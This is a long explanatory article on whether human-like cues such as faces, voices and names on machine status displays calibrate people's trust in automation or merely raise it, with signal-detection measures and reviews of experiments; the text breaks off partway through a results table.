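# Human-like cues in machine status displays: do they calibrate trust or only raise it?

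## What a human-like status display is, and what it might do to trust

Suppose a hospital pharmacy has a machine that reads handwritten prescriptions and types out the drug and dose. Beside each reading, the screen shows a small cartoon face that is usually neutral but sometimes looks puzzled, with one eyebrow up. The pharmacist has a hundred prescriptions to fill and no time to check every reading against the paper, so has to decide which ones to check. The face could help the pharmacist pick out the readings that are likely to be wrong, or it could make the machine seem like a conscientious colleague and so make the pharmacist more willing to accept any reading, right or wrong.

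The puzzled face is a human-like cue, meaning a feature of a machine that imitates a human one, such as a face, a name, a voice, a gesture or the word "I". It is also a status display, meaning anything a machine uses to show its current state. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot from Rethink Robotics, had eyes and eyebrows on a screen, and MIT News reported that they indicated the robot's status and where its attention was. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes a simulated self-driving car with a beating heart on its instrument panel. Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, described AI companies that want users to hand over their inboxes and credit cards, and that hope friendly mascots will close the "trust gap". One of these mascots is Jolly, the face of Meta's AI agent Muse. Closing that gap helps users only if the agents deserve more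 trust than people now give them.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate trust

Most of the vocabulary in this field goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that drew on research about trust between people as well as trust in machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the machine's advice, leaving it in control or not checking it.

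Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but do not have time to switch it on. Conversely, the pharmacist might doubt the machine but accept its readings because there is a queue. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may trust a system highly just because its answers agree with their own, without having assessed its advice. A questionnaire, the usual way to measure trust, therefore cannot replace a record of what people accepted and what they checked, because a mascot could raise the questionnaire score without changing behaviour.

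Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of undertrust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes another case of overtrust, in which a Tesla driver in China hit a parked car while not concentrating on the traffic. The driver had assumed from the company's promotion that the car could identify dangers by itself, but it was only partly automated.

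Avoiding both faults takes more than getting the overall amount of trust right. Lee and See divide appropriate trust into calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. If the prescription reader is very reliable and the pharmacist trusts it a lot, calibration is good.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the pharmacy tries two readers, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. If the pharmacist trusts them almost equally, resolution is poor.

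Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trusting some functions more than others, such as the machine's reading of drug names more than its reading of doses. Temporal specificity means that trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, dropping when a smudged sheet comes through and recovering with the next clean one.

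A puzzled face that comes and goes is mostly an attempt at temporal specificity, which matters because an average level of trust can be exactly right and still not help with any single decision. If the machine is right on 80 of 100 readings, and the pharmacist accepts 80 of them without knowing which are wrong, then on average the pharmacist will accept 64 right readings and 16 wrong ones, and will stop to check 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Acceptance matches reliability at 80%, but the pharmacist makes the correct choice only 68 times, and would have made it 80 times by accepting everything.

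For this reason, later work uses "calibration" more broadly. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, use "trust calibration" to mean how accurately people use a machine's advice. Raees and Papangelis prefer "appropriate reliance", which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. The broader sense is the relevant one when designers hope a cue will calibrate trust, because they want trust or reliance to follow the machine's reliability from case to case.

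### What designers add and what people attribute

Researchers use "anthropomorphism" both for a machine's human-like features and for people's perception of human qualities in it. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 studies that found seven different definitions; most commonly, the studies gave no definition. They propose using "anthropomorphism" when users perceive human qualities in a robot and "anthropomimesis" when developers design human-like features into one. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, make the same distinction under different names. Carter and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" for the design side, defining it as the incorporation of human-like features into automation. Whatever terms a given author uses, it is simplest to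 say that designers add human-like cues and people anthropomorphise.

Human-like cues should be distinguished from the human qualities people attribute to machines, because either can occur without the other. People attribute intentions to quite plain machines, and may attribute none to a machine with a carefully drawn face. When a cue does prompt an attribution, the designer does not control which one. Phillips and de Visser describe a hypothetical robot with eyes on the front of its head that moves away when a person approaches. One person concludes that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely giving way. An observer who knows something about robot design may infer that the robot doesn't use the eyes to see and that they are there to make people comfortable.

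A status display may work without users anthropomorphizing the machine. A driver can learn that a faster heartbeat on the instrument panel means poorer sensing without thinking the car is nervous.

Some of these displays can show confidence, meaning how likely the machine is to be right. The pharmacy's puzzled face is one example, and Carter and colleagues mention another from earlier research on semi-automated vehicles, a shrugging cartoon character. Others can show whether the machine is working, waiting or idle, as a chatbot's "typing" indicator does. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) groups this indicator with names, avatars and emojis as cues that may lead people to attribute human traits to chatbots.

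A display can also report intention, or what the machine is about to do. One of the people behind the robots Baxter and Sawyer told GE that their faces were not necessarily about being friendlier. The animated eyes glance at the spot where the arm is about to reach, so the movement does not surprise nearby workers. Finally, a display can report failure. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which Baxter's screen showed a sad face with explanatory text whenever the robot made an error.

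These categories overlap, and other people divide them differently. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on robots that signal their movements and sorts the messages into motion, attention, state and instruction.

Plain displays can also convey each kind of message. A row of bars can show confidence, an augmented-reality headset can draw the robot's planned path, and an amber light on a robotic vacuum cleaner can show that it is unable to start. Designers therefore need a reason to choose a human-like display. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat because people's hearts speed up when they must decide on uncertain information, so a faster beat should be a natural sign of a machine in difficulty. They decided against facial expressions because they wanted to show several levels of uncertainty, and small differences between expressions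 are hard to read.

### Decorative and state-carrying cues

For calibrating trust, the most important property of a human-like cue is whether it changes with the machine's state. A state-carrying cue does, so it can help the user predict errors, whereas a decorative cue gives no information about that state.

The same feature can be decorative or state-carrying. A smile painted on a delivery robot is decorative. If the face is instead shown on a screen and frowns whenever the sensors are working poorly, it is state-carrying. The two robots would look identical while the sensors are working well. So a question such as "do faces calibrate trust?" has no general answer, because the answer depends on what the face is connected to.

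Movement alone is not enough either, as a design by Carter and colleagues shows. Their participants looked through a simulated submarine periscope and classified ships by type and heading, with spoken advice from a system named SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and never right in fog, which made it right on about half the images overall. The researchers made three versions of one man's voice. The first was a monotone. In the second, the pitch randomly rose, as in a question, or fell, as in a statement. In the third, it fell on the answers SAM got right and rose on those it got wrong.

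The random and informative voices are equally human-like in style, and both vary from moment to moment, but only the informative voice is state-carrying. It also offers functional specificity, since a rising pitch on the heading and a falling pitch on the ship's type would direct the listener to the part that needed checking. The researchers also varied SAM's picture, showing some participants a humanoid robot and others a bare camera lens, but the picture was decorative in both cases.

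Few real machines could match SAM's informative voice, because the experimenters knew which answers were wrong and set the pitch accordingly. A working machine can at best estimate its own chance of error. The heartbeat that Kunze and colleagues built is closer to what a real car could do. Its rate followed visibility in fog, which degrades the sensors, and rose steadily from 50 beats a minute when visibility was above about a kilometre to 140 when it was below about 90 metres. The heartbeat indicated a cause of failure, but the car might still cope in thick fog or fail on a clear road. The value of a state-carrying cue therefore depends on how much more often it appears when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

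Even a good state-carrying cue is partly decorative. A robot that frowns when it is working badly still has a face when it is working well, so its face will always have whatever effect faces generally have on people.

### Two rival predictions

Human-like cues might only raise trust because a face or a voice can trigger the habits people have from dealing with one another. Users may then assume that the machine has something like human competence. The cues may also affect trust in another way. Lee and See say trust rests on performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built, and whether it is meant to help the user). A fixed friendly face has no bearing on performance, but it may well suggest good intentions. Users can't judge from general competence or good intentions whether a particular answer is correct, so this argument predicts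 that they will accept more of the machine's right advice and also more of its wrong advice.

The opposite argument is that the cue gives people useful information. Carter and colleagues built their experiment on a model in which trust is a person's confidence that they can predict the machine's errors. In that model, a human-like cue improves calibration only if it communicates something useful and that information helps the person foresee failures. If it does, the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice should widen.

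Invented figures for the pharmacy show how different the outcomes would be. The machine again gives 80 right readings and 20 wrong ones.

| | Right readings accepted (of 80) | Wrong readings accepted (of 20) | All readings accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No face | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 66 |
| Face that only raises trust | 68 (85%) | 14 (70%) | 82 |
| Face that calibrates | 64 (80%) | 5 (25%) | 69 |

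Telling the two faces apart requires separate counts of how often the pharmacist accepts right advice and wrong advice, and researchers have numerical measures for this. Anyone who looked only at the last column would prefer the face that merely raises trust, because it brings overall acceptance to 82%, close to the machine's true reliability of 80%. But with that face, the pharmacist lets through more misread prescriptions than before.

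Raising trust can still be worthwhile, however. Compared with no face, it saves the pharmacist 12 needless checks but leads to 4 more accepted errors. This is an improvement if an accepted error does less harm than three needless checks, which is probably true for a machine that suggests songs but is not true for one that suggests drug doses. The trade-off also gets worse as the machine becomes less reliable, because raising trust then prevents fewer needless checks and lets more errors through.

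Both predictions could be true of the same face. It could raise acceptance overall because it is a face, and also widen the gap between acceptance when the machine is right and when it is wrong by frowning at the proper times. A constantly worried face might do neither and lower acceptance of everything. SAM's random voice is useful for separating these effects because it keeps the human-like style of the informative voice but removes the information.

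The model that Carter and colleagues used also predicts that any extra trust that comes from appearance will fade as the machine disappoints people, whereas the benefit of an informative cue will grow as they learn what it means. It implies that the human form is not essential, since any medium that conveys the chance of error, including a percentage, should help. The argument for a face or a voice would then be that people can understand a doubtful tone quickly and without training. Lee and See give that argument some support, since they hold that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust unless its presentation suits the way people form trust.

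## How to tell better-calibrated trust from higher trust

Suppose a researcher adds the puzzled face to the prescription reader, and pharmacists' average score on a trust questionnaire rises from 4 to 5 out of 7. The score could rise whether the face calibrates their trust or only raises it, because the questionnaire measures their overall opinion of the machine. Calibration depends on how they treat its right advice and its wrong advice.

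### What a trust score can show

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version of it. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But according to the review, a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgment.

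An experiment with doctors suggests that higher trust scores predict accepting more advice, both right and wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had 20 doctors work through 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI adviser. For each patient, the doctors made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In cases where doctor and AI had first disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. One would expect the same pattern from a cue that only raises trust. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not set anyone's level of trust, and a few very trusting doctors could have supplied many of the high-trust cases.

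People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. In the periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues, questionnaire scores did not correlate with calibrated behaviour among people who heard the random voice (r = −.001).

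Most research on human-like machines nevertheless measures trust by asking people about it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed research on trust and the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human machines can cause. It found 46 studies that used self-report alone and 7 that also recorded decisions or actions.

One possible remedy is to compare trust ratings with the machine's performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each. They defined calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. This is better than treating every rise in trust as good, because it counts excessive trust as an error. But the measure assumes that trust and accuracy share a scale, and it isn't obvious that 80 out of 100 is the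 right amount of trust in a machine that is right 80% of the time. Participants also found it hard to separate their trust in an assessment from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A researcher who knows which advice was right can avoid the problem by counting how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The standard method comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice they accept.

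To see how the method works, imagine that each reading strikes the pharmacist as more or less plausible. Right readings seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The pharmacist accepts every reading above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the middles of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. The formulas are:

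d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(.16) is about −1. d' is 0 if people accept right and wrong advice equally often. c is negative if they lean towards accepting advice and positive if they lean towards rejecting it.

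The figures below are invented. A correct decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| | H | F | d' | c | Correct decisions if advice is right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if advice is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | .70 | .50 | 0.52 | −0.26 | 60% | 68% |
| Decorative cue | .84 | .68 | 0.53 | −0.73 | 58% | 79% |
| State-carrying cue | .90 | .20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85% | 89% |

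With the decorative cue, people accept much more advice but are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Almost all of the change is in c, and d' hardly moves. With the state-carrying cue, d' is four times as large as it was without a cue, and c stays about the same.

The plain difference between H and F tends to shrink as both rates approach 100%, and the z function corrects for that. Uncorrected, the fall from 20 percentage points without a cue to 16 with the decorative one would wrongly suggest that people's judgment had got worse.

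The last two columns show why c also matters. As in the pharmacy, raising trust alone can improve decisions if the machine is good enough. The decorative cue leads to more correct decisions with the better machine and fewer with the worse one.

The better machine is right 90% of the time, and even people with the state-carrying cue do slightly worse than they would by accepting all its advice. They have the sensitivity to do better but are too cautious. If d' stayed at 2.12 and c fell to about −1.0, they would accept 98% of the right advice and 49% of the wrong advice, and about 93% of their decisions would be correct. That change could still do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting right advice.

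There is good evidence that people undertrust AI advice in some settings. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they adopted 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Those averages correspond to a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and strongly inclined to keep their own answer.

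Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.5, hardly better, but a c of about −0.3. The procedure still raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, mostly because the second person sided with the AI more often. In one dataset, people working alone could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51% correct), while the AI was right 87% of the time. Accepting more of the AI's advice would have let them match or beat the second-person procedure.

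The method has practical limits. The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers have to adjust the rates of anyone who accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong. F is measured only on wrong advice, and a machine that is right 90% of the time would give wrong advice in only three of 30 trials. Experimenters therefore often use machines that make many errors. SAM was right half the time, and so was the AI that Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They explain that with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust every answer are usually right, so every kind of explanation appears to work. But a cue that lowers accuracy in such an experiment could raise it with a better machine, as the decorative cue does in the table. Readers therefore need H and F as well as the overall accuracy.

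### How informative a cue has to be

The user's sensitivity also depends on the cue. Suppose that the prescription reader is wrong 20% of the time, and that an "unsure" face appears on 80% of its wrong readings and 10% of its right ones. In 100 readings, the face will appear on 16 of the 20 wrong readings and 8 of the 80 right ones. When it shows, the chance of an error is therefore 16 in 24, or 67%. When it does not, there are 4 wrong readings among 76, or 5%. Written as Bayes' rule, the calculation for the face is:

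P(wrong | face) = (.80 × .20) / (.80 × .20 + .10 × .80) = .67

Now suppose the face appears on only 20% of the wrong readings and still on 10% of the right ones. The chance of an error is 33% when the face appears and 18% when it does not. A pharmacist who sees no face has learned almost nothing, since the chance of an error was 20% to begin with.

The difference is the cue's diagnosticity, or how much more often it appears when the machine is wrong than when it is right. The strong face appears eight times as often on wrong readings as on right ones, and the weak face twice as often.

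Whether the face should change what the pharmacist does depends on how bad an accepted error is compared with a needless check. With the weak face, checking a flagged reading is worthwhile if an accepted error is more than twice as bad as a needless check. If it is more than 4.5 times as bad, the pharmacist should check the unflagged readings too, so the weak face is useful only between those two values. The strong face is useful whenever an accepted error is between 0.5 and 18 times as bad as a needless check.

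A pharmacist who accepted readings based only on whether the strong face was absent would have an H of .90 and an F of .20, the same as with the state-carrying cue in the table. Following the weak face in the same way would give an H of .90 and an F of .80, for a d' of only 0.44. People in the table reach 0.52 with no cue, so replacing one's own judgment with a weak cue can lower d'.

The chance that a strong face signals a real error also depends on the machine's error rate. If the reader improves until only 2% of its readings are wrong, and the strong face still appears on 80% of wrong readings and 10% of right ones, the chance of an error when it appears drops from 67% to 14%. The face distinguishes wrong readings from right ones as well as before, but most of its appearances are now false alarms.

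In the signal-detection model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if it has higher metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the pharmacy example, the reader with the strong face is right 80% of the time, and checking the 24 readings it flags in every hundred leaves 4 errors. With a reader that is right 90% of the time but has no face, checking 24 readings at random leaves between 7 and 8.

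### What other measures leave out

Researchers measure trust and reliance in many other ways, but none of those below can, on its own, distinguish better calibration from higher trust.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | A general opinion of the machine | Decisions about particular pieces of advice |
| Money sent in a trust game | Willingness to risk a loss to the machine | Any right or wrong advice |
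| Share of work given to the machine | The overall level of reliance | Whether the machine got the cases it handles well |
| Switching to the machine's answer | How much its advice sways people | Whether they switched to a right answer or a wrong one |
| Time spent monitoring | How much attention people pay | Whether they look at the right moments |

In a trust game, a player decides how much money to send to a partner, the amount grows on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a version of this game in ten countries, with an AI as the partner. Sending the AI more points showed more trust, but players were aware that they didn't know how it made decisions, so they had little basis for judging how many points they should send.

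Bets can come closer to measuring calibration. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet $2 of their pay either on a robot completing a task or on a coin toss. A sensible person bets on the robot only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of success, and the money gives them a reason to think before answering. If researchers collected many such bets while varying a status display, they could count bets on the robot as hits when it succeeded and as false alarms when it failed.

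The share of work people give a machine can show whether they trust it too much or too little overall. For example, people might choose how many images an automatic detector will sort for them, and the researcher can compare their choice with the number that would give the best result. But a person could choose the best number without knowing which images the detector gets wrong.

Carter and colleagues count attention among the behavioural measures of trust, reasoning that people watch a machine less when they trust it. But people may also look away because they are tired or busy, or because a good display lets them do so safely. For example, a pharmacist who checks the 24 readings with the strong face catches 16 of the 20 errors, while one who checks 50 readings at random catches about 10.

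### Measuring appropriate reliance on AI

Many experiments on AI advice still count how often people follow it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two differ in principle. Of the 22 experimental papers on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI and 8 reported how often they switched to its answer, neither of which depends on whether the AI was right. The most common measure, used in 16 papers, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which can rise simply because people follow a good AI more often.

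Other measures take the AI's correctness into account. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject, so they equal F and 1 − H. Raees and Papangelis found over-reliance in 13 papers but under-reliance in only 8. Measuring over-reliance alone is not enough, because a face that always looks worried could reduce it by making people reject all advice.

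*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two newer measures that use only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person did not switch when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, RAIR is H and RSR is 1 − F, both restricted to disagreements, so readers can calculate d' and c from the two measures.

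Disagreements matter because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers found the disagreements by having people answer before they saw the advice. But Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely less when they must commit to an answer first. Such experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a pharmacist who sees the machine's reading before looking at the handwriting.

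The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Palod and colleagues showed people AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, with 25 people in each of five groups. Their main measure was "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They concluded that reasoning traces, the text a model generates on its way to an answer, persuade people without informing them. They also concluded that only explanations with arguments for and against the answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

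The acceptance rates behind these results suggest something else:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

On these figures, the traces improved sensitivity about as much as the two-sided explanations did, and they also made people more willing to accept any answer. Each group was so small, though, that all these differences could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also called the two-sided group better calibrated because it accepted 57.3% of the answers, closest to the AI's true accuracy of 50%. But the group with no explanation also accepted 57.3%, and its members could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

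Accuracy can also stay the same while bias changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant recognising a theme that was present, so c measured people's readiness to say "yes", not their readiness to accept advice. People who saw AI recommendations were readier to report a theme on weak evidence than those who worked alone. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, with no significant difference in d' or overall accuracy. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their knowledge made no difference to c.

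All these counts are also based on how decisions turned out, so a reasonable decision can count as a mistake. A pharmacist who accepts the 76 readings without the strong face will accept 4 errors, but with a 5% chance of error each time, accepting them may have been reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. It then calculates how well this ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the real participants did. Any drop in performance is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The remaining gap between the constrained ideal and the real participants is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases.

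Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment with questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, so a display that only made these people more cautious would have helped them little.

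## Faces, names and voices that carry no information

A decorative cue carries no information about the machine's state, so any trust it adds must come from the cue itself. Experiments with such cues therefore most directly test the prediction that human likeness only raises trust. Their results are mixed and depend a good deal on whether researchers recorded people's statements about the machine or their behavior with it.

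### How a face could raise trust before the machine has done anything

Suppose the pharmacy's prescription reader is given a name, Anna, and a photograph of a smiling woman in a white coat. The pharmacist might now trust it more, even though its ability to read handwriting hasn't changed. The usual explanation for this has several steps.

The photograph makes the pharmacist think of a person. *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out an influential theory of why this happens. According to Epley's account in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, people know the world from a human point of view, so they automatically apply what they know about humans to everything else, and eyes or a voice can trigger that knowledge. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as predicting that people anthropomorphise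 more when they don't understand how a machine works, when they need to make sense of it to work with it, and when they want social contact. A busy pharmacist using opaque software meets at least two of these conditions.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that computers are "social actors", meaning that people apply to them the rules they use with each other, often without realising it. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) describes one finding from this research. People liked a synthetic voice more and found it more credible when its personality matched their own, although the match has no bearing on whether the voice is right.

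The pharmacist may then assume that Anna is competent. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, argue that people expect someone who thinks and plans to act more competently than someone who acts mindlessly, and expect the same of machines. On their account, the machine need not seem kind, since a military robot that appeared to think would seem better at killing and therefore more sinister.

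Or the pharmacist may assume that Anna means well. In an experiment by Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2019), people used an automated aid to identify suspected insurgents, and those who found the aid more human also trusted it more (r = .364). The aid's perceived ability explained part of this link, and its perceived benevolence and integrity explained another part. Perceived benevolence and integrity explained more of the link when the aid was less reliable. This is a little worrying, because an aid's apparent good intentions are a poorer reason to rely on it when it makes more mistakes.

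At the end of this chain, the pharmacist trusts Anna more without having compared any readings with the paper. But any step can fail. The photograph may not make the software seem human. If it does, it may suggest the wrong sort of human, just as a chatty financial adviser can seem friendly but unprofessional. And a pharmacist who reports more trust may still check just as many prescriptions.

### A car called Iris

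Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator and assigned each to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car. The second could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features and said what was about to happen. The third was the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that delivered the script instead of the experimenter.

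After about six minutes of driving, participants rated how much they trusted the car, how smart it was, and how well it could sense, anticipate and plan. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had designed to be unavoidable. The researchers recorded participants' heart rates, and 42 students watched videos of the drivers and judged how startled each one looked.

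People attributed more of a mind to Iris than to the plain self-driving car (Cohen's d = 0.65, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.65 standard deviations). Iris also scored higher on an overall measure of trust (d = 0.48), and people blamed it less for the crash (d = 0.44).

The overall measure combined eight questionnaire items with how calm people stayed during the crash. Questionnaire scores alone did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars (p = .14), but people's calmness clearly did (d = 0.68). Waytz and colleagues call this calmness behavioural trust, reasoning that people who trust a car will be more relaxed when something alarming happens. But it does not measure reliance, such as leaving the car in control or failing to check it. The closest measure of reliance was how long drivers looked away from the road, and nobody looked away enough for the researchers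 to compare the groups. The car also never made a mistake of its own, so there was no unwarranted trust to find. With a car that might need the driver to take over, unusual calm in an emergency could be a bad sign.

Iris's voice may also have carried information. Both self-driving groups heard what was about to happen, but one heard it from the experimenter and the other from the car. A driver could reasonably conclude that a car which announces what is coming can anticipate it to some degree, and "how well it could anticipate" was one of the questions that measured perceived mind. Some of the effect attributed to human likeness might therefore be an ordinary inference from the car's announcements.

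Waytz and colleagues also found that perceived mind statistically accounted for the rise in trust. But they ran that analysis across all three cars, including the ordinary one, so much of the pattern could come from a self-driving car seeming smarter than one that cannot drive itself.

### A doctor's photograph

Pak and colleagues tested a cue that carried no information. Forty-five students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of them diabetic, answered 30 questions about managing diabetes. A third of each group worked alone. The others had a simulated smartphone app that suggested an answer, with a picture of either gears or a smiling young female doctor. Both versions of the app were right on 20 of the 30 questions.

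Users could agree with the suggestion, disagree and choose from the other options, or "peek" at the other options first, which took 30 seconds. The researchers used these choices to score dependence from 1 (disagreeing at once) to 4 (agreeing at once).

| | Students, gears | Students, doctor | Older adults, gears | Older adults, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
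| Dependence (1–4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| Seconds per question | 43 | 27 | 78 | 76 |

The photograph of the doctor raised stated trust only among the students, but it raised dependence in both age groups. The older adults followed the app more without reporting more trust in it, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the photograph's effect on them.

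Pak and colleagues suggest that more trust led to more dependence and so to better and faster performance, but their tests support this only in part. Participants performed better with either app than alone, but the doctor app and the gears app did not differ significantly in accuracy or, with the age groups combined, in speed.

The photograph could also have produced the small rise in accuracy simply by making people agree more often. Someone who agreed with all 30 suggestions would have scored 67%, and people who saw the doctor scored 65% or 66%. Those who worked alone scored about 50%, so following the app generally improved accuracy. If the app had been right on 10 questions and wrong on 20, the same increase in agreement would probably have lowered scores. The dependence score can't show whether people became more selective or only agreed more often, because it rises equally whether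 the suggestion they accept is right or wrong.

It's also hard to say how much of the effect came from seeing a person and how much from seeing a doctor. A stethoscope alone might have produced some of it. A photograph of someone in an unrelated job, such as a plumber, would have been a useful comparison.

### Saying and doing

In the diabetes experiment, some people changed their behaviour but not their ratings. Kulms and Kopp found the reverse in *More human-likeness, more trust?* (2019). Their participants worked towards a joint goal with a partner that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human, and that offered them advice. People gave higher trust ratings to the more human-like partners, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it.

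This lessens the concern about overtrust, at least when people can see how the advice turns out or can judge it for themselves, as the pharmacist could by looking at the paper. A driver in fog may not be able to judge the advice.

Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission in which participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct.

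In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether a life-sized robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Initial answers were right 72% of the time, but answers given after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. These figures imply that people accepted about 72% of the robot's correct objections and 53% of its incorrect ones. They had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong, but not nearly enough to keep random advice from making their answers worse.

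The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied the robot's human likeness:

| Robot | Answers changed when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid with expressions, gestures and conversation | 67.9% |
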